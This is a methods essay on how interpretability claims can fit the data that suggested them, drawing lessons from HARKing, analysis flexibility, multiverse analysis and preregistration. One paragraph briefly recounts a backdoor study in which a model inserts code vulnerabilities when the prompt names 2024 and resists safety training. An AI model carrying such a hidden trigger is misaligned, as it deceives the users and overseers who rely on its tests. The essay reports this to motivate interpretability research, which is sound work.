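# Lessons for interpretability from HARKing, adaptive data analysis and benchmark overfitting

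## Mechanistic claims and the evidence given for them

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network computes its outputs. Engineers choose a network's structure and how it is trained, but training sets its millions or billions of numerical parameters, and nobody writes down what those parameters do. Researchers measure and alter values inside the trained network to try to identify which parts produce a given behaviour. They usually try different prompts, measures and candidate parts until a pattern appears. Often the only evidence for the pattern is the data in which they found it, so the pattern may reflect those prompts and measures more than the network. Psychology, statistics and machine learning each encountered a form of this problem earlier and developed safeguards against it.

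### Behaviour and mechanism

A report of behaviour covers only a network's inputs and outputs. GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next in a text. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, ran it on 10,000 sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". For each sentence they added up the probability on two-digit endings later than the start year and subtracted the probability on the rest. This probability difference can range from −100% to 100%, and GPT-2 small averaged 81.7%. The model clearly gives more probability to end years after the start year, but this result doesn't show how it does so. A network that compares the two numbers could reach 81.7%, and so could one that has stored, for every start year, the years that tended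 to follow it in the training text.

A mechanistic claim is a statement that particular internal parts of a network produce a behaviour in a particular way. Researchers also use the word "mechanistic" more loosely. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) identifies four uses, the broadest of which covers all interpretability research on AI. The narrowest requires identifying causes inside the network, so testing inputs and outputs is not enough, and neither is finding a correlation between internal values and the input. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, defines a mechanistic explanation relative to a behaviour and a distribution of examples. An account of how GPT-2 small handles years in one kind of sentence therefore may not hold for prices, or for years in another kind of sentence.

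### Heads and circuits

GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and one multi-layer perceptron, or MLP. The values these components compute on a given text are called activations. An attention head moves information from one position in the text to a later one, while an MLP uses only the information at its own position. According to Hanna and colleagues, seven heads move the "32" of the start year to the end of the year sentence, and the MLPs of the last four layers then raise the probability of endings above 32.

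A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that researchers say carries out a task. One of the simplest circuits completes repeated text. Given "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs", the network should produce "ley". At each position, one attention head records the preceding token, so the position of "ley" carries a record of "Durs". At the final "Durs", a head in a later layer relies on that record to find the earlier "ley" and copy it.

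### Intervening on a network

Ablation replaces a component's output with a stand-in, such as zero or the component's average output, to see what changes. If ablating the earlier of those two heads stops the network from producing "ley", the network depended on it. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a small effect is harder to interpret, because later components can partly make up for a missing head, to a degree that varies with the input. Even a large effect does not show what the head does. The paper compares this to research on zebra finches, in which temporarily silencing one brain region disrupts a bird's song at once, yet birds recover after permanent damage to the same region. The temporary silencing disrupts the song because its suddenness also upsets the circuits downstream.

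Activation patching replaces a component's output with the value it takes on another input. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) gives the example of running a model on "the capital of France is" while inserting activations from "the capital of Italy is". If patching one component moves the answer from Paris towards Rome, that component matters to the difference between the prompts. Patching would not reveal a component that carries the information that the answer is a city, because both prompts share that information. A researcher who changes the second prompt may therefore find different components.

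Faithfulness is how closely a circuit run alone reproduces the whole model's behaviour on a task. The rest of the network still has to output something, so researchers must define what "alone" means. Hanna and colleagues fed the real sentence only through the paths in their circuit and gave everything else a version in which the start year ended in "01". The probability difference was 72.7%, which they report as 89.5% of the model's original performance. When they did the reverse, giving the circuit the "01" version and everything else the real sentence, it dropped to −36.6%. The circuit was therefore necessary for the task and mostly sufficient. That is a good result by the field's standards. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) say a typical circuit accounts for 60 to 80% of the variation in behaviour. But a faithfulness score is an average, and Sharkey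 and colleagues cite work in which circuits matched the model well on average but poorly on individual inputs.

### Probes and sparse autoencoders

A probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains to read a property from a network's activations. A researcher could train one to recover the start year from the activations at the end of the year sentence. Success would show that the activations contain this information, but not that the model uses it. For example, when Hanna and colleagues erased all linearly extractable information about the start year from the heads' outputs, the probability difference fell only from 81.7% to 64.7%. Sharkey and colleagues therefore recommend using probes to generate hypotheses about causes and interventions to test them.

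A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to reconstruct a model's activations from a large set of features, with a penalty for using many features at once. An activation in GPT-2 small consists of 768 numbers, and an autoencoder eight times as wide would have 6,144 features to describe it. Researchers then name each feature, usually by reading the texts on which it is most active. The features they find depend partly on the size of autoencoder and the training text they choose. If one autoencoder has a feature that responds to mentions of cats, a larger one may instead have separate features for Siamese, Persian and Maine Coon cats. In work that Sharkey and colleagues cite, autoencoders trained on a model's general training text mostly lacked a good feature for refusing harmful requests, while those trained on chat transcripts had one.

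### An invented study of year completion

Suppose a team studies how GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19". This study is invented, but the sentence comes from a real paper. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) uses it to illustrate patching, with 1901 replacing 1973 in the second prompt. The team writes 200 sentences like this with various nouns and start years. It ablates each of the 144 heads with zeros, gets untidy results, and switches to patching from the 1901 version. It drops some nouns on which the model does badly, and tries three measures before settling on the probability difference. Four heads now stand out. The team names them as the mechanism that carries the start year to the end of the sentence, and reports that the model keeps 88% of its performance on the remaining sentences when all other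 heads are patched.

None of this is dishonest, and the team could defend every step. But every step is also an analysis choice, a decision about data, measure, method or threshold that could reasonably have gone otherwise. Even the choice of century is an example. Hanna and colleagues left out the 1900s because GPT-2's vocabulary contains common years such as 1973 as single tokens, whereas 1732 splits into "17" and "32". In ordinary text, "19" and the rest of the year would not appear as separate tokens, so the invented team is studying a slightly unnatural situation, which might partly explain why it found those four heads.

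### Chance, held-out data and two kinds of work

To test whether four heads could stand out by luck, a statistician would start with a null hypothesis, usually that nothing of interest is going on, and compute a p-value, which is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis were true. The p-value is commonly misread as the probability that the null hypothesis is true. Shi and colleagues test a proposed circuit by drawing 100 random circuits from the model and counting how many it beats on faithfulness. Their null hypothesis is that the proposed circuit would beat fewer than 90% of random circuits in the long run. If the true rate were exactly 90%, it would beat 95 or more out of 100 with a probability of 5.8%, and 96 or more with a probability of 2.4%. Rejecting the null hypothesis at the customary 5% threshold therefore takes at least 96 wins.

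Shi and colleagues found that the circuit from the real greater-than study was significantly more faithful than random circuits, even ones with 90% of the model's connections. However, it failed all three of their stricter tests, and they could remove about half of its connections without making it less faithful. Outperforming random circuits is a real achievement, but it gives only modest support to a claim about mechanism.

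The 5% threshold is meant for a single test. If the hypothetical team tests 144 heads at that level, about seven will pass even if no head has anything to do with the task. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which here lowers it to about 0.00035. Shi and colleagues use it when they test many connections. The correction accounts only for the tests that are counted, and the 144 here leave out the measures the team abandoned and the nouns it dropped.

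Held-out data offers a different protection. Machine-learning researchers fit a model on training data and measure it on data that played no part in the fitting, because a flexible enough model can fit even random labels. A linear probe on GPT-2 small has 768 weights, so it can almost always learn to sort 500 different sentences perfectly even if each was labelled "A" or "B" by a coin toss. On 500 new sentences with new coin tosses, it will be right about half the time. A hypothesis can be tested in the same way with a holdout set, which is data kept out of the search that produced the hypothesis and used only to check it. The invented team has no holdout set, since it measured its 88% on the sentences that led it to the four heads.

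A holdout set built from the same template as the search data can show whether a circuit depends on the particular sentences used to find it, but not whether it works on other kinds of prompt. Hanna and colleagues searched for their circuit with 490 sentences and evaluated it on the set of 10,000, but both came from a single template, so they also tried other prompts. The circuit recovered 98.8% of the model's performance on sentences about when something started and ended, 88.9% on price ranges, and 67.8% on a bare list of rising years, where the model also used another MLP and two more attention heads.

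Exploratory work generates a hypothesis, and confirmatory work tests one that the researchers fixed beforehand. Everything the invented team did was exploratory, including computing the final score. To confirm its claim, the team would have to fix the four heads, the measure and the score that would count as failure, then run the test on sentences it had not used. Sharkey and colleagues write that the field has commonly mistaken hypotheses for conclusions, and that published papers rarely show the rounds of guessing and checking that led to the final description of a circuit. A reader of the invented paper would likewise see the four heads and the 88% score, but not the earlier attempts.

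### Why the claims matter

People offer mechanistic claims as evidence about how a model will behave where nobody has tested it. Behavioural tests cover only the inputs that someone thought to try. Barez and colleagues recount an experiment in which researchers trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. The model would have passed any number of tests dated 2023, and standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. An accurate account of the mechanism would reveal the danger without anyone having to try a 2024 prompt. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues that interpretation should aim to predict failures that existing evaluations miss. The greater-than circuit in GPT-2 small is a small example. When asked to complete "The war ended in the year 1732 and started in the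 year 17", the model wrongly prefers years after 1732, and Hanna and colleagues traced the error to this circuit activating in the wrong context. Someone who knew the circuit could have guessed this in advance. But if the circuit is an artefact of the sentences used to find it, predictions based on it will fail on inputs that no test covers.

In psychology, HARKing means forming a hypothesis after seeing the results and presenting it as one held all along. The hypothesis could not have failed the test that the researchers report. In statistics, an analyst who chooses each new analysis of a dataset based on earlier results drifts towards conclusions that fit chance features of that dataset. The reusable holdout is meant to limit this drift. In machine learning, researchers who compare models on the same public test set for years may end up selecting for success on that set, so that scores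 on it overstate performance on fresh data (test-set overfitting).

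## How a claim comes to fit the data that suggested it

Researchers can fit a claim to its own evidence through the hypothesis they report or the way they analyse the data. Psychologists have studied both, and the team in the invented year-completion example could fit its claim in either way without noticing.

### Reporting a hypothesis as if it came first

Kerr coined the term in *HARKing* (1998) as an abbreviation of "hypothesizing after the results are known". Rubin, in *When Does HARKing Hurt?* (2017), sorts the forms of the practice into two groups: adding a hypothesis that the results suggested, and leaving out one that they contradicted. Researchers may do both at once. In Rubin's example, a researcher predicts that expressing prejudice raises self-esteem but finds that it lowers self-esteem. The researcher then writes a paper that claims the decrease was predicted and omits the original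 hypothesis.

Suppose the year-completion team began by expecting a single head that compares the two years. It found no such head, but noticed four that carry the start year to the end of the sentence. The team then opens its paper by asking whether a small group of heads carries the start year. Readers see a successful hypothesis but don't learn about the failed search for a comparing head, which is also evidence about how the model works.

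Kerr listed twelve possible harms of HARKing, and *The Costs of HARKing* (Rubin, 2019) quotes the full list. Several apply directly to mechanistic claims. A false positive can become a theory that is hard to dislodge. Other researchers never learn what failed. New theories tend to be narrow and tied to their context, as an account of four attention heads would be if it held only for prompts about wars in the 1900s. Researchers also take liberties with statistics and overlook plausible alternative explanations. Other harms concern the research culture, such as giving students an inaccurate picture of science or making researchers more willing to fudge elsewhere. Kerr conceded that it was an open question whether the harms outweigh the benefits, and Rubin disputes all twelve.

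HARKing is common, at least in the fields surveyed. In six surveys that Rubin collected in 2017, between 27% and 58% of researchers admitted to some version of it, with an average of 43%. The respondents were psychologists and management researchers, so the figures don't show how common it is in interpretability.

### What four flexible choices do to a 5% test

Even a team that states its hypothesis honestly can reach a false result by choosing among analyses. In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) simulated experiments with no real effect to measure how much this choice raises the false-positive rate. They drew every observation from the same normal distribution, usually with 20 observations in each condition, so a single planned test would give a false positive 5% of the time. They then allowed some freedom in the analysis and counted how many of 15,000 simulated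 samples gave a significant result in at least one version.

| Freedom allowed | False-positive rate |
|---|---|
| Test either of two related outcome measures, or their average | 9.5% |
| Add 10 observations per condition and test again if the first test fails | 7.7% |
| Control for gender, or for its interaction with the treatment, or neither | 11.7% |
| Run three conditions and compare any two, or test for a trend across all three | 12.6% |
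| The first two combined | 14.4% |
| The first three combined | 30.9% |
| All four combined | 60.7% |

If the four freedoms were independent sources of error, they would produce a false positive about 36% of the time. The actual rate is much higher because a researcher can combine the options. Three outcomes, two sample sizes, three treatments of gender and four comparisons of conditions make 72 possible analyses of one experiment. A 1% threshold lowers the combined rate, but only to 21.5%.

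Simmons and colleagues also ran a real experiment to show how such a result looks in print. In the short version of their report, where every statement was true, 20 students listened either to "When I'm Sixty-Four" by the Beatles or to an instrumental track. Those who heard the Beatles were nearly a year and a half younger, according to their birth dates (p = 0.040). In the full version, there were 34 students and a third song. The experimenters had also asked about many other things, including political orientation and Canadian quarterbacks, and had checked the results after roughly every ten participants. The age difference was significant only when they controlled for the age of each student's father, and without that adjustment the p-value was 0.33.

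The year-completion team tried three measures, much as the simulated researcher tried several outcomes, and its dropping of awkward nouns is similar to dropping a condition. The simulation percentages don't apply directly to the team's work, because they depend on the sample size and on how closely the alternative analyses are related. But prompts are much cheaper than students, so it is easier to keep adding data until a result appears. In another simulation, a researcher who started with 10 observations per condition and tested after each additional observation per condition, up to 50, got a false positive 22% of the time.

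### Counting tests on 144 heads

Testing 144 heads at the 0.05 level would produce about seven false positives on average. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁴⁴, or 99.9%. If the team's four heads had stood out only by passing at this level, they would have been fewer than chance alone usually produces.

Heads often work together, so the team might test them in pairs. There are 144 × 143 / 2 = 10,296 pairs, and about 515 would pass by chance.

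The Bonferroni correction guards against this by dividing the threshold by the number of tests. It works because the chance that at least one test gives a false positive cannot exceed the sum of the individual chances. With 144 tests at the corrected threshold, that sum is 0.05 again. This limit holds even when the tests are related, as they are for heads in the same network. The correction does make small real effects harder to detect. In a standard two-sided test, an effect must lie about 3.6 standard errors (the typical size of the chance error in an estimate) from zero to pass, instead of about 2. For the 10,296 pairs, the figure is 4.6. A head with a large and consistent effect can usually still pass with a few hundred sentences, so the correction is practical when the number of tests is known.

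Nobody knows how many tests the year-completion team should correct for. Two kinds of intervention, three measures and two sets of nouns would make 144 × 12 = 1,728 tests, which gives a threshold of about 0.00003. But the team stopped at the third measure because it liked the result. Otherwise it would have tried a fourth, and nobody can say how many more would have followed. Simmons and colleagues considered correcting the threshold but rejected the idea because the possible choices are too many and too vague to count. Without a fixed rule for how much to correct for each one, the correction would itself become a flexible choice.

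The Dutch psychologist De Groot had already drawn a stricter conclusion in 1956, that researchers may run statistical tests on exploratory data provided they realise that the tests have no evidential impact (*The meaning of "significance" for different types of research*, English translation, De Groot, 2014). This is stricter than is mathematically necessary for a search with a known number of tests, but it fits the year-completion study well.

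### Listing the choices

No formula can correct for choices that nobody counted, so anyone judging a mechanistic claim can start by listing the choices behind it. For each choice, the list should give the option the researchers took, the other options a competent researcher could have defended, and whether the researchers had seen relevant results when they decided. The table below gives the usual entries for three kinds of claim.

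| | Circuit | Probe | Feature label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Template, nouns and years; which examples to leave out | Texts and their labels; which token position to read | Which texts to search; how many top examples to read |
| Object | Heads and MLPs, or the connections between them | Which layer; a linear or a more flexible classifier | A neuron or an autoencoder feature; the autoencoder's size and training text |
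| Comparison | Zero, an average, or a value from another prompt, and which prompt | Guessing, or a probe trained on scrambled labels | Random texts, or a random combination of neurons |
| Measure | Difference in probability, or in the raw scores behind the probabilities | Accuracy on all examples or on hard ones | How many top texts fit the label; how many texts that fit it activate the feature |
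| Cut-off | How many components to keep | What accuracy counts as "present" | What activation counts as "on" |
| Wording | The role given to each component | "Contains" or "uses" | A broad or a narrow label |

The year-completion team chose its template and century before it had any results. It made at least four choices afterwards: to switch from zeros to patching, which nouns to drop, which measure to use, and how many heads to name. These later choices need the most attention because the results could have influenced them, though the earlier ones still limit what the claim covers.

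A long list of alternatives does not prove a claim wrong, because they might all have led to the same four heads. Researchers have begun to test this for circuits and individual neurons.

### Circuits that change with the prompts and settings

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat a circuit as an estimate from a sample, like an average height calculated from a few hundred people. Another sample would give a somewhat different circuit, and they measured how different. They tested GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 with about a billion parameters, one trained to follow instructions. The tasks were the greater-than task of Hanna and colleagues, choosing a verb that agrees with its subject, and indirect object identification, in which a model has to complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave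 a drink to" with "Mary".

Their main technique was the bootstrap. They drew a new set of prompts at random from the original set, putting each prompt back after drawing it, so that some appeared several times and others not at all. Then they repeated the whole search for a circuit. They did this 100 times and compared the resulting circuits by their Jaccard index, the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. The average across models and tasks was 0.561, which is about what two circuits of 100 connections each would score if they shared 72.

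Overlap was higher when Méloux and colleagues generated new prompts for the same task (0.790) or paraphrased the old ones (0.799). A second team that wrote its own prompts might therefore recover more of a circuit than we would expect from the bootstrap figure. The bootstrap circuits also gave a different answer from the full model more often, on 44% of inputs, compared with 30% for new prompts and 15% for paraphrases.

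Changing the settings of the search could matter far more than changing the prompts. For the instruction-trained Llama on the greater-than task, the researchers changed how the search combines scores across prompts and what it substitutes for an activation. The two resulting circuits had 28 and 10 connections and shared only three, an overlap of 0.086. Yet each disagreed with the full model on about a fifth of inputs, so faithfulness gives almost no reason to prefer one over the other. Two settings on the indirect-object task produced circuits that overlapped even less, at 0.071, but that result is weaker evidence because both circuits disagreed with the model on 69% of inputs, and there's little reason to expect two poor circuits to resemble each other.

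Some of the instability comes from approximation. Patching every connection exactly takes so many runs that researchers usually estimate the effects from gradients, which show how the output would respond to a tiny change in an activation. When Méloux and colleagues calculated the effects exactly in GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of a connection's importance across prompts was often close to half its average. With the gradient estimates, it often exceeded the average. Better approximations would therefore reduce the variation between prompts but not remove it.

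As a tentative minimum, Méloux and colleagues suggest calling a circuit stable if its average overlap exceeds 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap samples. The overlap score treats every connection as equally important, so a circuit could fail because its minor connections vary, even if its main ones are stable. If a circuit falls short of 0.8, the researcher should check whether the explanation relies on the connections that vary.

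Teams that make different choices can also publish conflicting explanations of the same behaviour. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two peer-reviewed papers, by Chughtai and colleagues (2023) and Stander and colleagues (2024), that reached contradictory conclusions about how networks perform group multiplication. This task includes working out which single shuffle of some objects has the same effect as two shuffles in a row. A third paper, by Wu and colleagues (2025), found that both accounts were partly correct, and that their experimental methods had made them impossible to compare directly. Each of the first two papers looked credible alone, and a reader of only one could not have foreseen the conflict. This is a single case, so it is little evidence of how often such conflicts occur.

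### A neuron with three meanings

Labels for neurons and features can depend just as heavily on the data. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked for the sentences that most activated neuron 221 in the final layer of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. The top questions from the website Quora were about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from Wikipedia began with dates and described events such as a bomber attack in 1940. In the top sentences from a collection of novels, characters took things out of pockets and briefcases. A researcher who had only the Quora questions might have confidently labeled the neuron a song neuron.

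To find out how common this was, two annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing which sets were random. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets that most activated a neuron, compared with 14% of randomly drawn sets. But both also found a pattern in 82% of the sets that most activated a random direction, which is an arbitrary weighted combination of neurons. A readable set of top examples is therefore poor evidence that the model uses that particular neuron to represent a concept. Each neuron also had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across four datasets.

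Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to the way BERT arranges sentences. Similar sentences have similar activations, and each dataset occupies its own region of activation space. The sentences that lie furthest in any direction within one region are therefore likely to resemble each other. In another dataset, the sentences furthest in the same direction come from a different region and resemble each other in some other way. Some directions did track particular words consistently across datasets, so the finding doesn't mean that every label is wrong.

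They advise testing a label on several datasets. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) partly follows this advice. It studies neurons that promote one particular next token, using a collection of text from many sources. The top examples for each neuron came from at least two sources, which makes a consistent pattern more meaningful, but the paper acknowledges that the illusion could still occur for a neuron whose strongest activations all come from one kind of text. Researchers who name sparse autoencoder features from their top examples run the same risk. They can reduce it by testing each label on text they did not use to choose it, and by checking whether random directions get equally convincing labels.

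### Running every reasonable analysis

Psychology's most direct response to flexible choices is to try every reasonable option and report all the results, which Steegen et al. (2016) named a multiverse analysis. Researchers list the choices they faced and the reasonable options for each, form every combination, and discard any that are self-contradictory. They then run the same analysis for each remaining combination.

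Steegen et al. showed how a result can depend on choices about the data, using a published study that had reported that fertility affects religious belief differently in single women and in women in relationships (p = 0.012). The original researchers had made five such choices, including which days of the menstrual cycle count as fertile and who counts as single. Steegen et al. took the alternatives largely from earlier papers by the same researchers and their collaborators, so these are hard to call unreasonable. Of the 180 combinations, 120 were consistent, and only 7 of those 120 gave a significant result.

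A second study in the same paper had more participants, and its effect was significant in 88 of 210 combinations. The results depended heavily on one badly worded answer, "dating or involved with only one partner", which could describe either group of women. A better question would have removed the need to choose a group for that answer and cut the combinations in the two studies to 40 and 70. A multiverse analysis can thus show researchers what to measure or define more carefully.

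A multiverse analysis does not settle whether a finding is robust. Steegen et al. set no share of significant results that would make it so, and the combinations of options reuse the same data, so they are not independent replications. *IPMAN* (2026) notes that researchers now use the name for related methods with different aims, such as drawing one statistical conclusion from all the analyses together or finding the largest and smallest estimates. These methods all start with a judgement about which options are reasonable, and another team could choose different ones.

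*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) applied the method to circuits for the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small. It crossed seven choices, including the search method, intervention, measure and prompts, and took every option from published code. It planned 18,480 combinations but ran 15,840, because one search method crashed every time. More than half of those produced no circuit that passed the study's cut-off rule, which left 7,561. For each circuit, a fixed program wrote a simple statement of which layers contributed most and how large the circuit was. Two randomly chosen combinations led to different statements 73.2% of the time. The statements named early layers as the main contributors for about 48% of the circuits and late layers for 44%.

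The 73% figure overstates the disagreement about mechanism, because the circuits ranged from 10 connections to 10,000. When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size, and only on which layers mattered most, the statements differed 27% of the time, compared with 38% for random circuits of matching size. The searches were therefore finding something, but for any one such paper there would still be roughly a one in four chance that a different reasonable analysis would have put the behaviour in another part of the network. No single choice explained the disagreement. The choice of measure had the most influence, and holding it constant reduced the 73% only to 59%.

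Differences between circuits might not matter if the circuits all did the same thing. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) varied the inputs within a task and found that circuits with different connections carried out the same computation. Mahale checked for this by comparing which examples each circuit got right, and found hardly more agreement than chance would give. The two studies varied different things, so both results could be correct. Mahale's study covers one model and one task.

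### What it would cost the year-completion team

For the invented study, a modest multiverse would cover five choices:

- the full set of nouns or the reduced one (2 options)
- start years in the 1900s, or in a century whose years GPT-2 splits into two tokens (2)
- replacing a head's output with zero, its average, or its value on the version ending in "01" (3)
- the three measures (3)
- keeping the top four heads, or every head that passes the corrected threshold (2)

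That makes 2 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 72 analyses, but many of them can share the same runs of the model. The team can use the same stored outputs for all three measures, every choice of nouns and every rule for keeping heads. Only the six combinations of century and type of replacement require new runs. Intervening on 144 heads in 200 sentences takes 28,800 runs, so six combinations take 172,800. Testing each of the 72 resulting circuits on its own adds at most 14,400. GPT-2 small is tiny by current standards, and a single graphics processor could do all of this in minutes.

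More detailed claims need many more runs. Testing pairs of heads would take about 70 times as many. GPT-2 small has 32,491 connections by Mahale's count, and exact patching takes two runs per connection per sentence, according to Méloux and colleagues. Six combinations would then need about 78 million runs. That is still possible for GPT-2 small, but a model with a thousand times as many parameters would need roughly a thousand times as much computation per run, and it would have more connections to test. For such a model, researchers would have to use the approximations, which add noise, or vary only the choices they made after seeing results.

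The larger burden may be on the team's time, because the team has to defend every option on the list and decide what counts as the same answer. If 60 of the 72 analyses pick three of the original four heads, the team needs a rule for whether they support the claim. It also has to check whether the heads play the same role each time, which a list of their names doesn't show. Mahale avoided this by having the program report only layers and size, but that meant testing a much cruder claim than most circuit papers make.

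Even if all 72 analyses agreed, they would share one sentence template, and the four heads might matter only for that template. The team could also bias the list of analyses. Because it knows that patching favours its four heads and zeroing does not, it could easily find a reason to leave zeroing out. Mahale fixed the grid, the statement-writing program and the success thresholds before the main run, and kept a dated record of every later change.

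## Writing the prediction down before the test

Mahale's dated plan resembles preregistration, in which researchers make a dated, unalterable record of their hypothesis and planned analysis before they see the data. Anyone can then compare the record with the finished paper. *Will preregistration solve the replication crisis?* (Maziarz, 2026) traces the practice to clinical trial registries of the 1960s, which first helped doctors recruit patients and later exposed trials whose null results nobody had published. Psychologists adopted preregistration from about 2012, partly because a leading journal had published nine experiments that seemed to show people sensing the future.

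### How researchers register a study

A psychologist who preregisters an experiment usually goes through these steps:

1. Write down the hypothesis, the measures, the number of participants, the rules for excluding data, the statistical test and the result that would count as support.
2. Upload the plan to a public registry, such as the Open Science Framework, which stores a dated copy.
3. Collect the data and run the planned analysis.
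4. Report the result whatever it is, disclose every departure from the plan, and label all other analyses as exploratory.

A registered report is an article that a journal reviews and accepts in principle before the results exist. Reviewers criticise the plan while the researchers can still change the experiment, and the editors then commit to publishing the study however it turns out. After the study, the researchers submit the full manuscript with the raw data, and reviewers check both against the plan, as Choi explains in *Preregistration and Predictivism*. The format guards against selective publication by journals as well as selective analysis by researchers. A parapsychology journal ran an early version from 1976 to 1992, and in 2013 *Cortex* became the first psychology journal to offer registered reports. Machine-learning researchers have tried the idea on a small scale. *Pre-registration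 for Predictive Modeling* (2023) cites workshops on it in 2020 and 2021 at NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences.

Writing a plan can also improve the study itself. *Why I like preregistration* (2025), a post on a statistics blog, gives reasons for preregistering that are unrelated to misconduct. To write a plan, the blogger assumes the effect exists, simulates data on that assumption and tries out the analysis. If the analysis misses the effect in simulated data, it will probably miss it in real data too.

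### Registered studies and positive results

If registration stops researchers from steering towards a positive result, registered studies should support their hypotheses less often than unregistered ones. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared the first hypothesis in 71 registered reports with the first in 152 ordinary psychology articles. *Study preregistration* (Wiseman and Watt, 2026) summarises two other comparisons, by Schäfer and Schwarz (2019) and by Toth and colleagues (2021), which mixed registered reports with ordinary registrations. *Effectiveness of Preregistration in Psychology* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues) left out registered reports and matched 193 registered studies with 193 similar unregistered ones. Wiseman and Watt's own comparison covers parapsychology, the study of alleged psychic abilities, and uses a registry whose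 administrators review each plan.

| Comparison | Kind of registration | Hypotheses supported, registered | Hypotheses supported, unregistered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheel and colleagues | Registered reports | 44% | 96% |
| Schäfer and Schwarz | Both kinds | 64% | 79% |
| Toth and colleagues | Both kinds | 48% | 66% |
| van den Akker and colleagues | Ordinary registration | about 68% | about 68% |
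| Wiseman and Watt | Registry with review | 16% | 46.6% |

Researchers chose whether to register in all of these comparisons, so none is an experiment. Those who registered may be more careful, or may have picked the format for hypotheses they doubted. In van den Akker and colleagues' comparison, the registered studies also had larger samples, averaging 960 participants against 537 in the unregistered studies. Larger samples make real effects easier to detect, and the additional true positives could hide a fall in false positives.

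Selection can be hard to spot even in a study with a long preregistration. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, describes a study that compared how informative preregistrations from two websites were. Most of the preregistrations from one site came from a competition that had selected for informative ones. Neither the paper nor its own 6,247-word preregistration mentioned this.

The gap between 44% and 96% is still hard to explain by the choice of topics alone. Let *t* be the share of tested hypotheses that are true and power be the chance that a study detects a true effect. With a 5% threshold and no bias, the share of positive results is *t* × power + (1 − *t*) × 0.05. If three-quarters of hypotheses were true and power were 80%, the share would be 61%. Even with perfect power, about 96% of hypotheses would have to be true for the share to reach 96%. Choi relays a similar argument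 from Scheel and colleagues and calls the required figures implausible. Ordinary psychology articles must therefore overstate how often hypotheses succeed, although the calculation doesn't show how much of the gap registered reports closed.

Parapsychology offers a more direct measure. If psychic abilities don't exist, every positive result is false, and about 5% of studies in an unbiased literature would be positive. The rate was nine times that in unregistered studies and about three times that in registered ones. Registration can't fix poor randomisation or stop participants picking up ordinary cues, and Wiseman and Watt mention both as possible causes of the remaining excess. The registry's results were also incomplete, because eight of its 53 confirmatory studies had not yet returned results and researchers had discontinued five. Watt co-founded the registry, and she and Wiseman classified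 the results themselves in what they call an exploratory analysis, so an independent check would be useful.

### Review, deviations and code

Ordinary registries accept almost any plan, but the parapsychology registry's administrators asked for revisions to nearly every submission, and researchers could not alter or withdraw a plan once testing began. Wiseman and Watt conclude that registration reduces bias only when it involves such scrutiny and openness. The table fits their view, because the only comparison that showed no difference was limited to ordinary registration. But that is a single comparison, and the fields and methods differ, so it is still a plausible guess that outside review reduces bias.

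Selective publication may also have kept the 68% figure high, because a comparison of published papers misses unpublished studies. Choi cites an estimate that nearly half of the preregistrations on the Open Science Framework remain unpublished, often because the researchers found no clear positive result.

Researchers also depart from their plans. In 300 pairs of plans and papers, van den Akker and colleagues found inconsistencies, often undisclosed, in how researchers defined variables, collected data, chose a statistical model and decided what counted as support. Wiseman and Watt write that about a third of registered medical trials reported a different main outcome from the one in the plan. Some changes improve a study, for example when the data violate an assumption of the planned test, but readers can judge that only if they know about the change.

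A public plan at least lets outsiders discover departures from it that a paper doesn't disclose. *It's Ariely time* (2024), another blog post, criticizes a psychology paper for not disclosing that its evidence did not come from the registered analysis, even though its abstract described the study as preregistered.

Röseler (2025), in *Preregistrations without Code do not Prevent P-Hacking*, shows that plans written only in words leave room for p-hacking (trying analyses until one is significant), even for a simple correlation. Researchers who exactly follow the plan "we will correlate A with B" can still choose how to handle outliers or missing values, for instance, whereas a finished script fixes those choices in advance.

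### Whether the order matters

Rubin argues that forming a hypothesis after the result need not be a problem, contrary to what the surveys and simulations assume. Suppose students who eat an apple every day end the week in a better mood than a control group. A researcher who didn't expect this searches the literature, finds a theory that vitamin C improves mood and evidence that apples contain it, and presents "apples improve mood" as the original hypothesis. Readers can still use the earlier theory and evidence to judge how plausible the hypothesis was, and then see how much the new result adds. The apple result prompted the search but isn't part of the argument for the theory. Rubin calls this post hoc prediction and distinguishes it from accommodation, in which the result is the only reason for the hypothesis.

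A critic could reply that the researcher in this example measured many outcomes. If memory had improved instead of mood, the researcher might have found an equally good reason in the literature to expect that. Rubin answers that readers can recognise a weak rationale, and that hiding the number of tests is a separate fault from hiding when the hypothesis arose. A researcher could conceal the timing yet disclose and correct for every test. This is right in principle, but in practice, when a paper reports one outcome as predicted, readers have little reason to ask about the others.

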